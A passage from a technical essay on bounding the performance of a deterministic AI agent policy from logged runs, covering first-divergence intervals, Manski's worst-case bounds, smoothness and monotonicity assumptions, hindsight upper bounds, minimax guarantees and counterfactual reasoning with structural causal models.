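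It is hard to tell from the log whether a simulator extrapolates badly. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how accurately a simulator predicted held-out parts of the log and how well it estimated the target policies' performance. They suggest using the simulator to rank candidate policies, then doing a small number of real runs with those that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart.

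## What interval for the average score do the logs support?

Even without the extra information from forks or simulators, the log determines part of the target policy's average value exactly, because two deterministic policies behave identically until they first disagree. The rest is unknown, but an evaluator can bound its effect on the average.

### The part that both policies share

The evaluator first queries the target policy along each recorded run to find the first divergence, if there is one. Before that point, both policies give every recorded action a probability of 1, so the probability of the history depends only on the environment, which is the same for both policies. The target policy would therefore produce each run with no divergence, and reach each point of first divergence, as often as the logging policy does. The runs with no divergence would also have the same scores.

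This splits the target policy's average value, V, into two parts:

V = A + d × m

Here A is the average recorded score when every diverging run counts as 0, d is the share of runs that diverge, and m is the target policy's average score on those runs. The log gives A and d. It contains nothing about m, which could be anywhere on the scoring scale, so V lies between

A + d × (lowest score) and A + d × (highest score)

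The width of this interval is d times the length of the scale, where d, for whole runs, is the support divergence. Long runs don't in themselves widen the interval, but they give the policies more chances to disagree. If two deterministic policies disagreed as often as Gonuguntla's models did after an early switch, the interval would cover at least three-quarters of the scale.

### A hundred tasks

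Suppose the logging policy has attempted 100 bugs in a deterministic environment, scoring 1 for a fix and 0 for a failure. The target policy would take the same actions from start to finish on 70 of them, and the logging policy fixed 42 of those. The policies diverge on the other 30, and the logging policy fixed 8 of those.

A is therefore 0.42 and d is 0.30, and the interval for the target policy runs from 0.42 to 0.72. The logging policy's 8 fixes on diverging tasks don't enter the calculation, because it made them with actions that the target policy would not have taken. Anyone who reports a single number has to fill in the 30 missing scores somehow:

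| Assumption about the 30 diverging tasks | Fixes | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The target fixes none (plain weighting) | 0 | 0.42 |
| It fixes as many as the logging policy did | 8 | 0.50 |
| It succeeds as often as on the other 70 (self-normalized weighting) | 18 | 0.60 |
| It fixes all of them | 30 | 0.72 |

Plain weighting divides the 42 fixes by 100, and self-normalized weighting divides them by 70. The second result is near the middle of the interval, but that doesn't make it more reliable, because the two groups of tasks aren't alike. The logging policy succeeded on 60% of the agreeing tasks and only 27% of the diverging ones. The diverging bugs may be harder, or the logging policy may have chosen badly on them and the target would have done much better.

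The logging policy's own average is 0.50, so the target could be anywhere from 0.08 worse to 0.22 better. The logging policy's average always falls within the target's interval, because its scores on the diverging runs are on the same scale as the target's. Without further assumptions, a deterministic log can therefore never show that the target policy is strictly better or strictly worse. At most, it can rule out one of the two. For example, if the logging policy had failed on all 30 diverging tasks, the target could not have done worse.

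The target's score is known exactly on each of the 70 agreeing tasks and could be 0 or 1 on each of the others. If a run can earn partial scores, the interval for a diverging run covers every score still attainable when it first diverges.

### Why the log can't narrow it further

We can prove that this interval is the best possible by extending the earlier argument with two versions of the repair agent's environment. The versions differ only in what follows the target policy's action at a first divergence, an action the logging policy never takes. Every run that includes such an action gets the lowest score in one version and the highest in the other. In intermediate versions, such a run gets the highest score with probability p and the lowest otherwise.

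The logs have the same distribution in all of these environments, but the target policy's average value moves from one end of the interval to the other as p goes from 0 to 1. Every value in the interval is therefore the true average in some environment consistent with the logs. Narrowing the interval would require ruling out some of these environments using information that isn't in the logs.

If the average covers only these 100 bugs and the environment is deterministic, the target must fix a whole number of them. Its average can then take 31 values, from 0.42 to 0.72 in steps of 0.01, and the log contains no evidence for one over another.

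### Points earned before the divergence

When a task awards points along the way, the target policy keeps the points the logging policy earned before the first divergence and can't recover points already lost. Each diverging run then has its own interval, whose ends are the points already earned plus the least and the most that could follow.

Suppose each task gives 0.2 for reproducing the failure before the first edit and 0.8 for fixing the bug. On all 30 diverging tasks, the policies first differ after the first edit, so both earn the 0.2 on the same 20 tasks and miss it on the other 10. If the remaining 70 tasks still total 42 points, the target's total is at least 42 + 20 × 0.2 = 46 and at most 42 + 20 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 = 70. The interval for the average score narrows from 0.42–0.72 to 0.46–0.70.

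*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) gives a general procedure for computing bounds for sequences of medical treatments. It works backwards from the final outcomes. Where the log contains the target's action in a given state, and no hidden factor influenced both the choice and what followed, the procedure uses the recorded frequencies of the next states. Where the log doesn't contain the action, it assumes the worst possible next state for the lower bound and the best for the upper. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that these bounds cannot be tightened under their assumptions. If the state is the complete history, the procedure gives the first-divergence bound, because every history that follows an unrecorded action is also unrecorded.

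Defining the state in less detail can narrow the interval. Suppose the target policy makes the same two edits as the logging policy in the opposite order, then continues as recorded. It diverges at the first step, but the files are identical after the second. If the environment responds only to the files, the target policy gets the recorded score. Alvarez and Ferrando let the evaluator use such knowledge by specifying which states can follow each action. Saving known text to a file, for example, has only one possible result. The evaluator must be right that nothing besides the files, such as when a command ran, affects the environment's responses.

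### Replacing unknown scores with forks

Suppose the evaluator can restore some of the environments and runs the target policy from the first divergence on 10 of the 30 diverging tasks. The policy fixes 6. That makes 48 known fixes and 20 unknown scores, so the interval is 0.48 to 0.68. This requires no extrapolation, because the 10 new scores are the ones the target policy would have earned.

Each fork narrows the interval by 0.01 whatever its result, since a fix raises the lower end and a failure lowers the upper end. The evaluator can choose the 10 tasks that are easiest to restore, because they don't have to be a random sample. If runs earn partial scores, it makes sense to start with those that have the most points still open. A random sample would also let the evaluator estimate the results for the 20 remaining tasks, though with sampling error.

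The evaluator may not need to fork all 30. Three more fixes would raise the interval's lower end to 0.51, above the logging policy's 0.50, which would show that the target is better on these tasks.

### Manski's worst-case bounds

The first-divergence bound applies an idea from Charles Manski's *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988) to runs with many steps. Manski considers surveys in which some answers are missing. As in the earlier example of patients lost from a study, the interval's width is the range of possible answers times the missing share, whatever the observed answers were.

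His example comes from a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in December 1985 and could find only 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home. The share of all 106 with a home was therefore between 21/106 and 63/106, or 20% and 59%. Among 31 women, the researchers found 14, of whom 3 had a home, which gives 10% to 65%. The men they could not find correspond to the diverging tasks. If we assumed that those men had homes at the same rate as the men who were found, we would get 33%, by the same calculation that gives 0.60 for the repair agent.

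Manski also deals with quantities that have no upper limit, and an agent's running cost can be treated as one. A few enormous values among the missing cases could raise the average by any amount, but the missing cases can't change a proportion by more than their share of the total. If 50 of the 70 agreeing runs cost less than a dollar, then between 50% and 80% of the target policy's runs would cost less than a dollar, even though the log gives no upper bound on their average cost.

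Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, applied this reasoning to comparing treatments. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), an econometrics blog post, explains that you find the lowest possible average if everyone were treated by assuming that every untreated person would have had the worst possible outcome under treatment. The average if nobody were treated has a similar interval. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first interval is as wide as the untreated share, and the second is as wide as the treated share. The interval for the difference between the two averages has a width of 1, the sum of those shares, and always includes zero.

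The target policy is easier to compare with the logging policy than with another unrecorded policy, because the logging policy's average is known and the runs where the two agree cancel out. The difference in the example therefore has an interval only 0.30 wide. If two unrecorded policies both diverge from the log on the same 30 tasks, either could be better by up to 0.30, because the log contains no evidence of whether they would have chosen the same actions after diverging.

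These bounds remain valid when the record omits something that influenced the decisions. For example, a doctor may give a drug to patients who look especially ill, without recording why. Weighted estimates can then be biased even with full overlap. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show that a small hidden influence on every decision can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The worst-case bound avoids this bias because it doesn't assume that patients who received the target's treatment resemble those who didn't. It is wider as a result, and Namkoong and colleagues observe that bounds of this kind are often too conservative for choosing between policies.

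### Assuming that similar cases have similar scores

A narrower interval requires an assumption about unrecorded actions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* with a deterministic rule used in a Wisconsin court. The rule adds up points for factors such as a pending charge or a prior violent conviction and flags an arrestee as a risk for violent crime if the total reaches 4. Arrestees with the same factors always get the same flag, so the 1,891 cases contain no overlap.

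They considered every outcome model that fit the data and met certain restrictions, then looked for a new rule that would do best under the least favorable model. They could safely flag fewer people if they assigned a small enough harm to a new violent crime, but the method kept the existing rule if the assigned harm was large. For a separate recommendation about cash bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change.

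Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use a similar assumption to estimate a given policy's value. They split the value into a part with overlap, which they estimate by weighting, and a part without overlap, which they bound. They assume that the average score of an action changes only gradually from one situation to another:

| m(x) − m(x′) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

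Here m(x) is the action's average score in situation x, and L is a constant chosen by the evaluator. The assumption is only about averages, so individual results may still vary sharply between similar cases.

To find the lower bound, they set up a linear program, which is a search for the smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the action's average scores in the unsupported situations. The supported situations keep the averages estimated from the log, and every pair of situations has to satisfy the smoothness condition. With n cases there are about n²/2 constraints, but the solution is a simple formula:

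lowest m(x) = the largest value of m(x′) − L × distance(x, x′) over all supported x′

If the lower bound falls below the lowest possible score, that score replaces it. The upper bound is the smallest value of m(x′) + L × distance(x, x′), capped at the highest possible score.

The formula works because unsupported situations never tighten each other's bounds. A limit on x derived directly from a supported situation is always at least as tight as one derived from it through another unsupported situation. The lowest values could also all be true at once without contradicting the log. Even unlimited data would not give tighter bounds under the same assumption.

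The earlier agent tests when an edit looks risky and otherwise edits. Suppose its log shows that testing succeeds 70% of the time on bugs with a risk of 0.6 and 85% of the time on bugs with a risk of 0.9. The target policy would also test a bug with a risk of 0.4. With L = 1, the success rate for that bug must be at least 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 based on the first group and at least 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35 based on the second. The lower bound is the larger of these, 0.5, and the upper bound is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. For a bug with a risk of 0.1, which is further from the recorded tests, the interval widens to 0.2–1.

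### What L does

A larger L weakens the assumption and can widen the interval. For the bug with a risk of 0.4, the interval is 0.6 to 0.8 with L = 0.5 and the full range from 0 to 1 with L = 5. When L is large enough, the method gives Manski's worst-case bounds.

The log can rule out values of L that are too small. In the example, success rises by 0.15 between risks of 0.6 and 0.9, so L must be at least 0.5. Scores may change faster where there are no data, though, so the log can't confirm that any value is large enough. Khan and colleagues therefore advise against choosing one value in advance. They suggest finding the largest L at which a policy still meets some requirement, then judging whether that L is plausible. In one of their experiments, a policy was sure to reach a 4.5% click rate as long as L was no more than 0.5.

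That experiment used records from Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen articles at random. The researchers discarded some records to simulate a logging policy that showed certain users only the more promising half of the articles. They then evaluated policies that restricted fewer users. With L = 1, their intervals were 73.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds for the policy that differed most from the logging policy, and 91.5% narrower for the one that differed least. A fitted model without bounds overestimated these policies. The researchers report that at larger values of L, their intervals consistently overlapped with the confidence interval from randomly chosen articles, so this result gives less reassurance about the narrowest intervals.

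Another experiment turned a biological classification dataset into a decision problem. With 10,000 cases, the fitted model violated the limit L = 1 in every trial and L = 2 in about 89% of them. It always satisfied L = 3, and the intervals for that limit contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 97% of trials, compared with 99% for the worst-case bounds. But with only 1,000 cases, L = 2 passed every time, so a small log may not show that L is too low. On a simplified version of the same data, intervals from Ben-Michael and colleagues' method were 43% to 58% wider than the new ones, partly because that method also has to allow for errors in learning a policy.

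The logging policies in both experiments made random choices and ruled out only some actions. Tanaka and colleagues describe deterministic logging as a strict special case of this problem. It leaves only one supported action in each situation, so the formula still applies, but more of the target policy's value depends on it.

Stronger assumptions can reduce the interval to a single number. *DOLCE* uses users' earlier situations as well as their current ones. Two users who were in the same situation last week may be in different situations today and so receive different items, which can restore overlap among users with the same past. The estimate is unbiased if the reward model's errors depend only on the past situation and the action. The log can't be used to test this condition for actions that the logging policy never takes in the current situation.

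### How far apart are two agent states?

It is hard to find a distance that makes smoothness believable for a language-model agent. Two test reports may differ by a single word, "passed" or "failed", and lead to opposite scores. A one-character edit can stop a program from running. A text-based distance would require an L so large that the bounds would be no better than Manski's. Khan and colleagues warn similarly about distances that count how many categories differ between two cases.

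An evaluator could instead convert each history into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. But most points are far apart in a space with many dimensions, which again makes the bounds loose. The bounds also become harder to estimate as the number of features grows. Halving the average squared error takes about three times as much data with one feature and 32 times as much with eight, according to Khan and colleagues' formula.

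We could also define two states as close when the same actions lead to similar results in both. Smoothness would then hold by definition, but measuring the distance would require taking the actions that are missing from the log. No distance between states helps with an action the logging policy never takes in any state, because the log contains no result for that action to compare with.

Comparing tasks may be more promising. If we treat a whole run by the target policy as a single action, the log contains that action for the 70 tasks where the policies agree. The evaluator could rate each bug's difficulty from 0 to 1 and assume that the target's success rate changes gradually with difficulty. Suppose each of the 30 diverging tasks is 0.1 away in difficulty from a group of agreeing tasks with a 60% success rate. With L = 1, the target would succeed on 50% to 70% of the diverging tasks, or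 15 to 21 of them, and its overall average would be between 0.57 and 0.63.

The logging policy's results can test this assumption. Its success rate on the agreeing tasks is also 60%, so the assumption predicts that it fixed 15 to 21 of the diverging bugs, but it fixed only 8. Either the difficulty rating misses something that distinguishes the two groups, or L is at least 3.3 for the logging policy. Using that value for the target as well gives an interval of 0.50 to 0.70. The lower end matches the logging policy's average only because that policy's results determined L, so it isn't evidence that the target is at least as good. The interval is also not much narrower than 0.42 to 0.72, which requires no measure of distance.

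## Does knowing that the other policy is stronger narrow the interval?

The interval of 0.42 to 0.72 for the 100 bugs doesn't depend on how good the target policy is. But an evaluator often has a reason to think that it is stronger, perhaps because it is a newer model with better benchmark results. How much this helps depends on what "stronger" means:

| Claim about the target policy | Evidence that could support it | What it implies |
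|---|---|---|
| Better on average | Runs of both policies on a random sample of the tasks | Its average is at least the logging policy's |
| At least as good on every task | Repeated runs of both policies on each task | Its score on each task is at least the logging policy's |
| At least as good from every state | Forks from many states, including some the logging policy never reached | It does at least as well wherever it takes over |

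A policy that is at least as good as another from every state is also at least as good on every task, because each task starts in some state, and so it is at least as good on average. But a policy can be at least as good on average and still be worse on some tasks, and it can be at least as good on every task and still be worse from states where no task starts.

The logging policy averaged 0.50, so each of these claims narrows the interval to 0.50–0.72. This has the same effect as counting the 8 fixes on diverging tasks, which the earlier calculation had to exclude.

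The assumption that the target policy is stronger has to hold on these tasks, and a higher score on a public benchmark doesn't establish that it does. If the evaluator has already run the target on a random sample of these bugs, they can estimate its average directly from that sample. The assumption is therefore most useful when the evidence for it comes from other tasks, but it is also least certain then.

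### Changing one action at a time

Nobody can run a policy from every state. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, replaces that comparison with a condition on single actions. Let V(s) be the expected final score if the logging policy acts from state s to the end. Let Q(s, a) be the expected final score if the agent takes action a in state s and the logging policy then takes over. Suppose that in every state the target's action a′ satisfies

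Q(s, a′) ≥ V(s)

Then, from every state, the target's expected score is at least as high as the logging policy's.

To prove this for a three-step task, let W₀, W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the expected scores when the target chooses the first 0, 1, 2 or 3 actions and the logging policy chooses the rest. Each W differs from the one before it only in which policy chooses one action. The condition guarantees that, in any state the run has reached by then, the target's action is at least as good as the logging policy's when the logging policy acts afterwards. So W₀ ≤ W₁ ≤ W₂ ≤ W₃, where W₀ is the logging policy's value and W₃ is the target's. The same argument works from any state and for any number of steps.

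The theorem gives only a lower bound. Suppose the logging policy would ignore a test report and repeat its failed edit. Under that policy, running a test at the second step leads to a score of 0, the same as making another edit. The theorem guarantees the target policy a score of at least 0, but if the target policy reads the report and fixes the bug, it scores 1.

The performance difference lemma (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives the exact difference in value between two policies. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) uses it to derive guarantees of improvement. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the target's value minus the logging policy's is the expected sum of Q(s, a′) − V(s) over the steps of the target's run. In the example, the whole gain comes at the third step, after the agent has seen the report, and the log contains no state in which the agent has seen it. Forks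 can measure Q − V at recorded states, but the theorem applies only if the condition also holds in the states that only the target would reach.

Some training methods use the lemma to guarantee that each update improves the policy. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025), the established guarantees apply when an algorithm can store a separate value for each state, or nearly so. The paper derives a version for approximate values. A language model has far too many possible states to store a value for each, so more training alone doesn't guarantee that a later version of the model is better.

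### Comparing the policies task by task

The claim that the target is at least as good on every task is an example of what Manski (1997) calls a monotone response in *Monotone Treatment Response*. He orders the possible treatments and assumes that, for each person, a higher treatment never gives a lower outcome. Each person's recorded outcome then limits what their outcome could have been under other treatments, and adding up these limits gives a bound for the population. The method doesn't assume that people received their treatments in any particular way or that different people respond alike.

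Here the "people" are bugs and the "treatments" are the two policies, with the target ranked higher. Each recorded score is then a lower limit on the target's score for that bug. These limits again average 0.50, but we also know 8 specific diverging bugs that the target would fix, whereas the claim about averages implies only that it would fix at least 8 of the 30.

Whether the target is stronger on every task or only on average matters once the evaluator starts forking. Suppose they fork 10 of the 22 diverging bugs that the logging policy failed to fix, and the target fixes 4. Under the task-by-task assumption, the target has 42 + 8 + 4 = 54 certain fixes and 28 + 6 = 34 certain failures, so its interval is 0.54–0.66. If the target is only better on average, the interval is 0.50–0.66, because losses among the 8 diverging bugs that the logging policy fixed might offset the 4 new fixes.

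### When the stronger model does worse

Recent comparisons of models give little support for the task-by-task assumption. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ran several models four times on each of 69 long programming tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8% of its runs and Gemini 4 Argon in 10.1%. Yet Gemini solved 19 tasks (27.5%) at least once, compared with 17 (24.6%) for Claude, so Gemini solved at least two tasks on which Claude failed all four times. With only four runs per task, this could be luck, and Claude might still have the higher chance of success on every task. But the 8 fixes require an assumption about actual scores, and that assumption would have been wrong here.

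Further training of a single model can have similar effects. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), researchers trained web agents to resist malicious instructions and also tested them on 150 ordinary tasks, three times each. Each update in the first stage of training improved results on 23 to 28 tasks and worsened them on 19 to 21. The final update turned 48 bad runs into good ones and 33 good runs into bad ones, for a net gain of 15. Some of these changes are probably noise too.

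*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) used reproducible answers, so noise is a less likely explanation there. It studies "negative flips", questions that an old model answered correctly and its replacement gets wrong. These flips can occur even when the average improves, and as its title indicates, the paper found no signal that predicts them universally. Agents can also regress in other ways, such as by running out of steps, which the larger model did more often than the smaller one in one of Gonuguntla's batches.

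An evaluator could therefore allow for some losses. Suppose earlier updates suggest that the target would fail on at most 10% of the bugs the logging policy fixed, which is 5 of the 50. The two policies behave identically on 42 of the 50, so any losses must be among the other 8, and the target would fix at least 3 of them. The interval would be 0.45–0.72. This interval no longer shows that the target is better, but it relies on a loss rate that someone can measure on other tasks.

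### Where an upper bound can come from

None of these claims lowers the interval's upper end, 0.72, because a policy that fixed all 30 diverging bugs would also count as stronger. To lower it, the evaluator needs to know something about what the target policy can't do.

One possible assumption is about difficulty. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, warn against confusing a monotone response with monotone selection. In their schooling example, a monotone response means that more schooling would never lower a given person's wage. Monotone selection compares groups of people, and means that those who chose more schooling would, on average, earn at least as much as the others if everyone had the same schooling.

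For the bugs, the corresponding assumption is that the target fixes no more than 60% of the 30 diverging tasks, its rate on the other 70. It could then fix at most 18 of the 30, which with the lower bound gives an interval of 0.50–0.60. The logging policy's low success rate on the diverging tasks fits this assumption but, as before, doesn't establish it.

Other upper bounds apply to every policy, however strong. Suppose a seller has one item and three days to sell it. The recorded prices are 10, 14 and 9, and the logging policy sold on the first day. If the seller's decisions don't affect the prices, no policy could have earned more than 14 in this run.

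We don't need a bound if the other policy is specified. "Sell at the first price of 12 or more" would have earned 14, and "wait until the last day" would have earned 9. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, point out that when the rules are known and the only uncertainty comes from outside events, we can evaluate any policy by replaying the recorded events. This works even if the logging policy was deterministic. One of their applications is assigning virtual machines to servers in a data center, where the choice of server has little effect on later requests.

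If no policy is named, averaging the best result in hindsight over many recorded runs gives an upper bound on every policy's average value, because someone who must decide day by day can't do better than someone who already knows all the prices.

How close this bound is depends on how much it helps to know the future. Sinclair and colleagues give an example in which a sailor chooses a route before knowing the wind:

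| Wind | Probability | Time on route 1 | Time on route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.49 | 100 | 1 |
| West | 0.51 | 50 | 51 |

Without a forecast, the best policy is to take route 2 every time, which takes 26.5 on average. With perfect foresight the average is 26.0, so the bound is almost exact. Route 1 is the best choice in hindsight 51% of the time but takes 74.5 on average, so it would be a mistake to copy the choice that most often turns out best.

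### Taking away the benefit of foresight

For the seller, the hindsight bound can be much too high. Suppose tomorrow's price equals today's on average. No selling rule can then average more than the first day's price of 10, but the hindsight bound on this run is 14.

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, tighten such bounds by subtracting a penalty for using information from the future. Here the penalty can be the unexpected change in price while the seller still holds the item:

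| Day of sale | Price | Unexpected change so far | Price minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | +4 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | −1 | 10 |

Every choice now gives 10, so the bound equals the best achievable average. The method works because unexpected changes average zero for anyone who can't foresee them. Subtracting the penalty therefore doesn't change any real policy's average, and a person with foresight can still do at least as well after the penalty as any real policy. A rougher penalty gives a looser bound, so half the penalty, for example, would give 12 on this run.

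Brown and colleagues apply the method to an inventory problem in which finding the best policy would take about a trillion separate optimizations. They simulate a simple ordering rule and use the penalized bound to see how much better any rule could be. If the simple rule's result is close to the bound, a stronger policy can't improve on it much.

The penalty requires a model of how prices move. If prices tend to rise, the bound of 10 is wrong. The bound also applies only to averages, so a single run can exceed it. For example, the rule "sell at the first price of 12 or more" earned 14 in the recorded run, which is above the penalized bound but not above the simple hindsight bound.

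Hindsight is less helpful for the repair agent. Some sequence of commands would fix almost any bug, so the best possible score on a task is usually 1. The exceptions are tasks that nobody could complete, perhaps because the tests reject every correct patch. If 5 of the 30 diverging tasks were impossible, the upper end of the interval would fall from 0.72 to 0.67.

### What an optimal player is guaranteed

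An opponent in a game is harder to deal with than a list of prices because the opponent responds to the player's moves. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every position has a minimax value, the highest average result a player can guarantee from there against any opponent.

In the earlier card game, the minimax value is a third of a chip per hand. The player can guarantee it by always betting with the high card and betting with the low card a third of the time. The opponent can keep the player from averaging more by calling two-thirds of the bets.

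The opponent in the record called only 40% of the bets. Against that opponent, the optimal strategy still earns a third of a chip, while always betting earns 0.6 chips. But always betting has a weaker guarantee, because it earns nothing against an opponent who always calls. The minimax value is therefore a lower bound for an optimal target policy, but not for one that is merely stronger than the logging policy. It also doesn't limit what a policy can earn from a weak opponent.

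*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also states, in general terms, that optimal play ensures the value of the game but may not exploit an opponent's mistakes. In experiments from *Best of Both Worlds* (2025), minimax play gained nothing extra from one weak opponent, while another algorithm exploited weak opponents with almost no added risk of loss. Two policies can therefore have the same guarantee and get different results.

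Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* (2003) describes two chess games in which the guarantee didn't predict the outcome. Grandmaster Walter Browne had a king and queen against the king and rook of BELLE, a computer program with a complete table of perfect play. From both starting positions, Browne could have won the rook or given checkmate within 31 moves by playing perfectly. In the first game, he took too long and BELLE claimed a draw under the 50-move rule. After studying that game, he won the second on the 50th move.

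BELLE chose at random among moves that were equally good against a perfect opponent. Haworth estimates that choosing among them based on Browne's likely errors would have delayed him by about another quarter of a move, possibly enough for a second draw. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, built a program to make this endgame harder for people, who made larger errors on average against it than against a standard program.

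### Bounding a new model from an old trial

A model's strength sometimes affects the result even when its output stays the same. A doctor may ignore an alert from a system that often gives false alarms but act on the same alert from a reliable one. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) uses this idea to bound the effect of a new deterministic model from an earlier trial that randomly assigned hospitals to other models or to none.

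They assume that outcomes depend only on the patient, the model's output and a single measure of the model's performance. They also assume that better performance never makes the outcome worse for a given output, and that performance makes no difference when the output is neutral, such as no alert. Finally, they assume that outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

Where the new model gives no alert, the trial therefore identifies the average outcome for similar patients who also had no alert. Where it gives an alert, the recorded average is a lower bound if a less accurate model gave the same alert, and an upper bound if a more accurate model did. If no model in the trial gave an alert for such patients, the result could be any value on the outcome scale. Chen and Oberst prove that these bounds can't be tightened without further assumptions.

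In their simulation, there are four equally common groups of patients, and the trial included one model that alerted for group 1 and another that alerted for groups 2 and 3. Group 0 was the most likely to develop the disease but gained little from an alert. Their published probabilities give these results for two new models, ignoring sampling error:

| New model alerts for | Accuracy | True survival rate | Bounds from the trial |
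|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 0 and 1 | 62.5% | 48% | 36% to 63% |
| Groups 1, 2 and 3 | 47.5% | 71% | 70% to 83% |

The less accurate model saves more patients because it alerts for those who benefit most. The lower bound on its survival rate is above the 57% of the best model in the trial, so the old data show that it is an improvement. The more accurate model has a wider interval because no one in group 0 received an alert during the trial.

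Chen and Oberst's assumption about strength is easier to defend than the claim that a better model gets better results on every case, because it applies only to cases where the models give the same output. A trial with at least two models can also test it. The assumption is false if patients for whom both models gave the same output did worse under the more accurate model by more than chance would explain.

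## What would have happened in this very run?

A trial can show that a new model would save more patients without showing which ones, but sometimes we need to know about a single patient. In a malpractice case, as Oberst and Sontag point out, fault depends on whether the injury would have happened without the doctor's mistake. A developer may similarly ask whether the stronger agent would have fixed the bug in a particular failed run, given the same slow server and the same unlucky test.

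### Pearl's three steps

The usual tool for such questions is a structural causal model, which treats each event as a fixed function of its causes and a chance term. For an agent, this means

next state = f(state, action, u)

where u stands for everything random at that step. Once u has a value, the state and action settle what happens next. The policy chooses the action but doesn't influence u, so "the same chance events" means the same values of u.

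The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. Infer the chance terms from the record.
2. Replace the recorded action, or the whole policy, with the alternative.
3. Recompute the outcome from f and the inferred chance terms.

Morgenbesser's coin is an easy case. The record shows heads, so if we replace declining with betting, the bet wins. The case of the seller with three recorded prices is just as easy, because the prices were the only chance events.

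In a fully deterministic environment, there are no chance terms to infer, and one fork shows a deterministic target policy's result. But if chance plays a part, the record often omits u, and f is usually unknown too.

### Why perfect experiments leave the answer open

Suppose the repair agent's first attempt to download a package has failed. It can retry the same server, which works 50% of the time, or switch to a mirror, which works 60% of the time. In the recorded run, it retried and failed again. Would the mirror have worked in that run?

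Assume that we know both success rates exactly, from unlimited forks at this step. Each fork tries one option with a fresh draw of the chance events, so no fork shows what both options would have done under the same draw. There are four kinds of draw, and the forks don't tell us how common each kind is. These three mixtures all fit:

| Kind of draw | Mirror never hurts | Independent | Mirror always rescues |
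|---|---|---|---|
| Both would work | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Only the retry would work | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Only the mirror would work | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Neither would work | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Chance that the mirror would have worked, after a failed retry | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Let x be the share of draws in which only the mirror would work. The mirror works in 60% of draws and the retry in 50%, so x is at least 0.1. It is at most 0.5, because the retry fails in only half of all draws. After a recorded failure, the chance that the mirror would have worked is x divided by 0.5, which can be any value from 0.2 to 1.

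All three columns describe believable networks. In the first, failures come from the agent's own connection, so a failure would usually stop both downloads. In the last, traffic moves between the two servers, so one is free whenever the other is overloaded. More forks wouldn't help us choose between the columns, because all three give the same success rates, 50% and 60%.

The assumption that "the mirror never hurts" gives the lowest chance of a rescue. Under that assumption, the mirror works whenever the retry would have, which accounts for 50 of the mirror's 60 points and leaves only 10 for the draws in which the retry fails. So in this example, someone who believes that the stronger policy is at least as good under every draw should be less confident that it would have saved the failed run.

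The calculation also needs the 60% figure, which isn't in the log of an agent that always retries. From that log alone, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

### From an interval to a point

To get a single number, we have to choose f. Oberst and Sontag use an example with four outcomes to show how much depends on the choice:

| Outcome | Probability under the recorded action | Probability under the alternative |
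|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Suppose the environment draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1, and each outcome occupies a stretch of that range as long as its probability. The record shows outcome 2, so u was between 0.25 and 0.5. The alternative would have led to outcome 3 if the stretches come in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but to outcome 4 if they come in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. No experiment can distinguish these two environments. Rerunning a simulator with the same random numbers will give a definite answer, but that answer may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the outcomes.

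Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition called counterfactual stability. Another outcome can replace the recorded one only if the change of action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the recorded outcome's. Here the factor is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcome 4 could replace outcome 2.

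Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each possible outcome j, it draws an independent random number g(j) from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, and then selects

the outcome j with the largest value of log p(j) + g(j)

This reproduces any set of outcome probabilities exactly. A different action changes the probabilities p but leaves the draws g as they were.

In the download example, success and failure are equally likely after a retry, so a recorded failure means that g(failure) was larger than g(success). Switching to the mirror changes the probabilities to 0.6 for success and 0.4 for failure, which gives success an advantage of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The mirror would still have failed if g(failure) exceeded g(success) by more than that. This happens in 40% of draws, while g(failure) is larger by any amount in 50%. So after a failed retry, the mirror would also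 have failed with probability 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and succeeded with probability 0.2.

Oberst and Sontag prove that with two actions and two outcomes, stability implies that the action with the higher success rate never hurts. That is why the Gumbel-max answer matches the first column of the table. They also state that data can't distinguish this mechanism from any other that gives the same probabilities. The model therefore replaces the interval from 0.2 to 1 with its lowest value by assumption.

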